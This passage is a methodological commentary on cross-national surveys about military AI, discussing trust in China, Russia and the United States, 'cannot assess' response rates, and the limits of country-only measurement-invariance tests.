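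The military AI survey also asked how far people trust China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly, and the answers suggest further differences between countries. In Germany, people who trusted one power more tended to trust the others more, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.77. In China the alpha was 0.30, and people rated their own country 6.17 out of 7 and the United States 3.22. An average of the three answers may describe general trust in major powers in Germany, but it means little in China.

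The share of people who chose "cannot assess" for all six military uses also ranged widely across countries, from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. As with ties in a pairwise comparison, this option removes different shares of people from each country's results. Those who gave no usable answer were more often older, female and less educated, so the remaining sample is less balanced than the one the researchers recruited.

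One survey about weapons and one about essay writing aren't enough to establish that comparability fails mainly across countries. The surveys also differ in sample size, number of groups and the kind of group they compare. The usual CFI cut-offs may be less suitable for comparing nine countries than for comparing two groups. A fairer comparison would test a single questionnaire by country, age, gender and education in the same sample. Jungherr and colleagues recorded all four traits but report invariance tests only for country.
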